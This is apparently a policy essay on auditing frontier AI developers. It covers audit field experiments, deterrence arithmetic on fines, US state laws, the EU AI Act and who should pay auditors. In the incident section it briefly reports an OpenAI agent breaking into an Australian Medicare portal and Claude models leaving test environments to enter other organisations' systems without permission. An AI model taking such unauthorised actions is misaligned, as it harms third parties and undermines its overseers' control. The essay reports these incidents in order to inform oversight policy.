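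The two Gujarat experiments involved the same regulator, and the 473 plants in the audit experiment were also part of the inspection experiment. The estimated effect of extra inspections on pollution was close to zero, at −0.016 standard deviations for plants that got no letter. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be a reduction of almost 0.19 standard deviations, so the comparison makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that improving audits works better than adding inspections. The audit reform also raised the fee to nearly twice what plants had been paying.

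The researchers introduced all the changes in the audit experiment together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the payments for accuracy helped by themselves. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

Repeating the measurements would also be harder for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again two weeks later and expect a similar number. A second team could likewise rerun a safety test on a saved version of a model and compare the scores, but it would have trouble repeating an interview or a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If auditors examine eight training runs a year and the regulator rechecks each audit with a probability of 20%, there is a 17% chance that it rechecks none of them. With so few audits, the regulator could recheck a much larger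 share.

### Where audits clearly reduced violations

The largest increase in audit probability was in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages kept the usual 4% chance of a government audit, while for others it rose to 100%. Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent with engineers' independent estimates of what its road had cost. In villages that were certain to be audited, the share of spending that was missing fell by eight percentage points.

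An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* says that the government announced the higher audit probability, and calculates that the audits were worth their cost. The theory of commitment calls for such an announcement and predicts that violations will fall, as they did. But the experiment compared only 4% with 100%, so it can't show where the deterrence threshold lies. The whole effect might have appeared at 30%, or none of it until 90%. A regulator that can't afford to audit everything therefore learns little from the experiment about how low it can safely set its audit rate.

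Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Greater participation had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers know what they earned but can't easily tell how much gravel went into a road. AI company staff may be in a similar position. An engineer would know if a manager had told the team to skip a test, but might not know that the company had left part of its computing out of the log.

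The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, assigned some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on these inspections, reports that they led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented 66% more injuries at the places it inspected, at no extra cost, by choosing those where an inspection would help most. This agrees with the targeting result from Gujarat, though OSHA's random inspections also reduced injuries.

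The five-year effect is hard to reconcile with Achim and Knoepfle's model of trust and oversight, in which a partner that has just passed an inspection stops making an effort. One explanation is that inspections can lead to lasting changes. If an inspector makes a factory put a guard on a machine, the guard stays whether or not the factory expects another visit. Inspection games leave this out. An AI audit could have a lasting benefit if it led a developer to repair its monitoring or store its records more securely, but not if the violation was a skipped test on a model that the company had since replaced.

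Tax authorities often rely on information from third parties, such as customers or banks, that the taxpayer can't alter. This makes false reports riskier, but the taxpayer may still control other figures. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe a study by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) of firms in Ecuador. When the tax authority got better information about the firms' revenues, they reported higher revenues but also higher costs, and their total tax payments stayed the same.

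An AI developer could do much the same under a compute cap. If a cloud company told the regulator how many chip hours the developer had used, the developer would have to report the true total. It could then claim that more of those hours went to answering customers' questions, and fewer to training, than actually did. Independent evidence about one figure helps only if the regulator can also check the other figures in the calculation.

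### From experiments to a few large companies

In laboratory inspection games, unlike in most of these field experiments, the inspectors choose how often to inspect, so the games also test the theory's predictions about the regulator's choice. In Rauhut's experiments, both thieves and inspectors departed from the equilibrium in ways that reduced crime.

Frontier developers are much better advised than those volunteers and might come closer to the equilibrium. The Chilean fish sellers, who had no such advice, found the weaknesses in the inspections within a month. A regulator would be unwise to count on the extra deterrence seen in the laboratory.

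In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models replace the volunteers, playing regulators, AI developers and users in games with set payoffs. The developers and regulators were more likely to behave well when users trusted them fully than when that trust was conditional. With conditional trust, the users mostly ended up not trusting them.

The simulation is very weak evidence about how companies behave. The language models had no profits to lose, and they may have learned how people discuss such games from their training text. The simulation also varied users' trust rather than the price or probability of an audit. It would be dangerous for a regulator to rely on the result, because in the basic inspection game a developer does best by violating if it knows the regulator will accept every report.

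It would be better to run an experiment on the developers themselves, but there are too few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new audit policy had reduced violations from 20% of training runs to 10%, a regulator would need about 200 runs under the old policy and 200 under the new one. It would also have to know whether each run had actually broken the rules. Frontier developers might take decades to carry out that many large runs.

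The regulator could more easily measure how good its auditors are. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person meant to be watching reports it. A regulator could ask a developer to plant a false entry in its logs, or to remove the record of a safety test, without telling the auditors. If the auditors found 15 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 90%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the 12% that auditors managed in Gujarat. The regulator would have to make sure that the developer couldn't later pass off a real violation as a planted fault.

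## Who audits frontier developers, who pays and what a violation costs

By December 2026, only one American state had required frontier developers to undergo outside audits, and that requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. Other American rules mostly rely on developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The rules so far

California passed SB 53, the first of three similar state laws, in September 2025. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Earlier California proposals would also have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations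 Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law doesn't.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments create an office inside the state's financial regulator and charge developers for its running costs (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

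In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028.

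The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives its regulator stronger powers. Under Articles 92 and 93, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But parts of the Act, like the California and New York laws, still rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

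At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, in September 2026. The Accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duties. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

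| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Commission can fine model developers since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who inspects | No one | No one | Auditor hired by the developer | Commission or its experts | Auditor hired by the company |
| Who pays | State | Levy on developers | Developer pays the auditor, and a levy funds the agency | Commission | Company |
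| Fixed audit rate | None | None | Once a year | None | None |
| Guaranteed access | None | None | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Documents and the model, on request | None specified |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Fine for false statements | Same, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as California's rule, with New York's maximum | Same as California's rule, with Illinois's maximum | Same maximum, for misleading answers to the Commission | None |
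| Can the regulator stop a release? | No | Only over a missing filing or unpaid levy | Only over a missing filing or unpaid levy | Yes, and it can fine a developer that refuses | No |

California and Virginia have also started to build a market for auditors. California enacted two laws in 2026 that start work on audit standards and bar unregistered firms from auditing AI, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. Virginia asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. Neither state has yet required a developer to hire an auditor.

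Unlike the regulator in the AI example, no American regulator in the table can pay for more audits of training runs. In Illinois, every large developer will have an audit every year, so the probability of an audit will already be 100%. Compliance there will depend on the share of violations the auditor finds, which depends on how much auditing the developer pays for and how much it lets the auditor see.

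The European Commission is closer to the regulator in the example because it decides when to evaluate a model and has not committed to any rate. If it is willing to restrict models without proof of a violation, the earlier results suggest that a larger evaluation budget may have little effect on compliance until evaluations are cheap. If it requires proof, more evaluations should improve compliance much sooner.

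The Illinois auditor also applies an unusual standard, checking whether the developer has followed its own framework. The legislature left most of that framework's content to the developer. A company that promises a particular test before every release can fail the audit if it skips the test, but it probably can't fail if it promises only "appropriate testing". An audit could therefore encourage developers to promise less. Developers have to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, which may discourage them from weakening an existing promise but doesn't discourage a vague first version.

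All three states also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside that definition. A company is subject to the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its framework has to cover only the models above it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that threshold. Every year from 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

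### What the fines can deter

The formula for the deterrence threshold, gain/(gain + loss if caught), shows how much these fines can deter violations. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a set of safety tests, because it can release its model several weeks earlier. This figure is invented, but modest for a company that earns billions a year.

| Loss if caught | Where the figure comes from | Chance of detection needed |
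|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum fine for a first violation in all three states | 99.0% |
| $3 million | Maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois | 97.1% |
| $10 million | Maximum in an earlier version of California's bill | 90.9% |
| $300 million | Loss that gives the 25% threshold of the AI example | 25% |
| $600 million | 3% of turnover for a company with sales of $20 billion | 14.3% |

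The state laws deter even less than the 99% figure suggests, because that figure holds only if a developer that gets caught also loses the $100 million. It does in the AI example, where the regulator stops the release, but none of the three states gave its regulator the power to stop a release over a skipped test. A developer that keeps the $100 million and pays a $1 million fine is $99 million better off even if it is certain to be caught, so no number of audits will deter it. At a 25% chance of detection, a fine alone would have to reach $400 million to deter this violation.

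Changes to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Neither fine would deter a violation worth $100 million, but the cut matters more for smaller violations. If the chance of detection is 25% and the developer keeps the gain, a $10 million fine deters violations worth up to $2.5 million, while a $1 million fine deters those worth up to $250,000.

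The state fines are about the right size for paperwork violations, such as a late report or a missing summary, but far too small to influence a decision about when to release a frontier model. The maximum fine of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company subject to the rules for large developers.

Prosecutors could seek several fines for the same conduct. If a developer skips a test, publishes a report that claims it ran the test and breaks its own framework, the attorney general might count three violations. In Illinois, that could cost the developer $7 million. Reaching $300 million would take about 100 violations, each fined at the maximum, and a court seems very unlikely to accept that for one training run.

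The ban on developing a model without a current filing is weak for the same reason. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that hasn't filed a disclosure statement or paid its share of the regulator's costs may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. But the specified penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus whatever the developer owes. The filing contains little more than the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the regulator can't use it to hold back a model whose tests look doubtful.

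### Losses beyond the fine

A developer caught skipping tests could lose much more than the fine. Customers might cancel contracts, injured people might sue, and the company might delay the release to repeat the work. The table gives two invented guesses, in millions of dollars, for the same $100 million violation, mainly to show how much two reasonable people's guesses could differ.

| Loss | Low guess | High guess |
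|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 3 |
| Delay while the developer repeats the tests | 30 | 200 |
| Cancelled contracts | 10 | 150 |
| Lawsuits | 0 | 400 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 46 | 903 |
| Chance of detection needed | 68% | 10% |

A regulator that believed the high guess would think a 10% chance of detection was enough. If the low guess were right, the developer would break the rule every time at that chance of detection, unless the regulator could also hold unaudited models. A regulator without that power should plan for the low guess or make the losses more predictable.

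A delayed release is the easiest loss to make predictable, because a legislature can write it into law. A rule that bars release until the developer has run any test it skipped costs the state almost nothing and removes much of the gain from skipping. A month's delay also costs a large developer more than a small one.

Lawsuits are much less certain. The new laws in Illinois and New York create no right for private citizens to sue over violations, although existing rights to sue remain. Someone would usually have to suffer harm and prove that a skipped test caused it. A developer that skips a test on a model that turns out to be safe will probably never face such a claim.

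A violation damages a developer's reputation only if people hear about it. The Illinois law requires developers to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it, so a business customer or insurer could read that the auditor had found a material deviation from the framework. For a company that sells to banks and hospitals, this publicity may well do more harm than the $1 million fine.

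The Accord has no fine, so deterrence depends entirely on these other losses. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and argued that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In October, the White House task force that oversees the Accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer calculating its deterrence threshold would have no figure for that threat.

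### How incidents come to light now

Without audits, governments rely heavily on developers to report what went wrong, which can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

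A three-month delay could mean that a company was slow to notice what an agent did, slow to understand it or slow to tell anybody. An auditor with access to the agent's logs and the company's internal messages could find out which of these happened, but a government that receives only the final notice can't.

The state laws might not have made the report come any sooner. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But an incident qualifies only if loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its files causes death or injury, if there is catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at a health data portal that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. Narrowing the definition to incidents that cause harm was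 another change on the California Legislature's list.

The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened. A developer that monitors its agents closely must therefore report more incidents, and sooner, than one that hardly monitors them. An audit can partly correct this by testing how well the developer detects incidents.

Companies announced other incidents themselves. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. These companies deserve some credit for reporting them. But nobody outside the companies can tell what share of all incidents they announce, so a developer with many disclosures may be unusually careless or unusually honest, and customers who avoid the developer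 with the most would be punishing disclosure.

Employees are the other main source of information. California and Illinois specifically protect staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, but only if those staff are responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who saw a colleague delete a test record might have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

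### Who should pay the auditor

A regulator can pay auditors from a public budget, charge developers a levy to fund audits, or require each developer to hire its own auditor. The source of the money affects how many audits happen and whether the auditor has a reason to overlook violations.

If the public budget funds the audits, the auditor has no obligation to the developer. But this is also when the regulator is most tempted to save money by cancelling audits. Legislators can also cut the budget in a year without scandals, when compliance may be high because of the audits.

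A levy reduces this temptation because the regulator no longer bears the full cost of its audits. In the AI example with holds and no binding promise, suppose that auditing a developer with certainty costs 4. If the regulator charges developers for three-quarters of every audit, it acts as if the audit cost 1. The audit probability stays at the 25% threshold, but violations fall from 10% to 2.5%. The levy doesn't raise the threshold as long as every developer pays the same share whether or not it complies.

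In Illinois, each large developer pays a levy covering a share of the estimated cost for the current year plus any deficit from earlier years. An agency that can recover a deficit the following year doesn't have to audit less when prices rise, as one with a fixed budget does. However, the levy currently pays only for administration, and the agency does no audits of its own.

The drawback of a levy is that very few companies would pay it. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of the regulator's income, and if one left the state, the others' bills would each rise by a fifth. The regulator would therefore have reason to take a developer's threat to leave seriously.

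Under the third arrangement, which Illinois has chosen, the regulator can't cancel the audit to save money. But the auditor depends on its client, which led to so many false reports in Gujarat. The Illinois law forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from switching auditors the next year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years could lose $10 million by being strict. The law sets no fine for an auditor that is too lenient.

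A developer could also skip the audit. The maximum fine is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. AI analysis alone cost about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation, so a thorough annual audit could easily cost more than the fine. A well-known company is unlikely to skip the audit because a missing report would be obvious, but the law gives developers little financial reason to buy an expensive audit rather than a superficial one.

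The best arrangement is probably for developers to pay while the regulator picks the auditor, sets the fee and has a second team recheck some of the work. Illinois already has an agency that collects money from every large developer, so it could adopt this without finding a new source of funds. The industry as a whole would still pay the auditor, but no single developer could dismiss it.

### Should audits be compulsory?

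One argument for compulsory audits is that a company can easily withdraw voluntary access. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes outside evaluators' access until recently as "limited, precarious and often remote". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team desks, access badges and the right to publish its main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly expressed support. But Ough recalls that OpenAI set up a unit for long-term safety research in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

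A developer that accepts strict audits may release its models later than a rival that doesn't, so competition gives even a company that favours audits a reason to keep its own light. A legal duty to undergo audits puts the same burden on every developer it covers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise, and relies on government to verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs a stronger evaluation system. That seems right, since SB 53 itself gives no official a right to inspect anything.

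A $5 million audit would take about 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers, though critics object that audits are expensive. All three states count damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. A $5 million audit is worth its price if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion incident by half a percentage point, but nobody knows yet whether audits of AI developers achieve that.

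The objection about trade secrets has already influenced the law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators added protection for confidential information and clarified auditors' qualifications after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. Developers in Illinois can require auditors to work on site and bar them from copying documents or taking notes.

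Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a leak of model files could itself be dangerous. But auditors who can't take notes will struggle to compare a log with what engineers said about it, and auditors who can't copy records can't search them in bulk with their own software. The law also guarantees access only to "materials", which may not include interviews or the chance to run a test. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the main penalties, is guaranteed only a redacted report. A secure room with good search tools, and an unredacted copy for the attorney general, would protect secrets while hindering the audit less.

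Capture is a more serious worry. Auditors of frontier AI have perhaps half a dozen important clients, and their staff may hope to work for one of them later. The Transparency Coalition replies that accounting firms depend on their reputations, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But fear of collapse hadn't stopped Andersen from approving them. Assigning auditors centrally and rechecking their work would be a more dependable safeguard than reputation.

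The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Six companies each promised to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, and Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that public bodies might need hundreds of staff for this work. California's registration rule could reduce the supply at first because it excludes unregistered firms. Illinois has delayed its requirement until 2028, which gives firms time to train people, though models will have changed a great deal by then.

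Larger penalties would help because they lower the chance of audit needed to deter a violation. If the loss from being caught in a violation worth $100 million to the developer rose from $300 million to $900 million, the same auditors could cover two and a half times as many training runs.

The federal government reviews frontier models under a confidential, voluntary framework. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A regulator has good reason to hide which training runs it will audit, but not how often it audits or what happens to a developer that fails. If developers don't know the policy, it can't deter them as a binding announcement would, and the public can't tell whether the government is keeping to a policy it hasn't seen.
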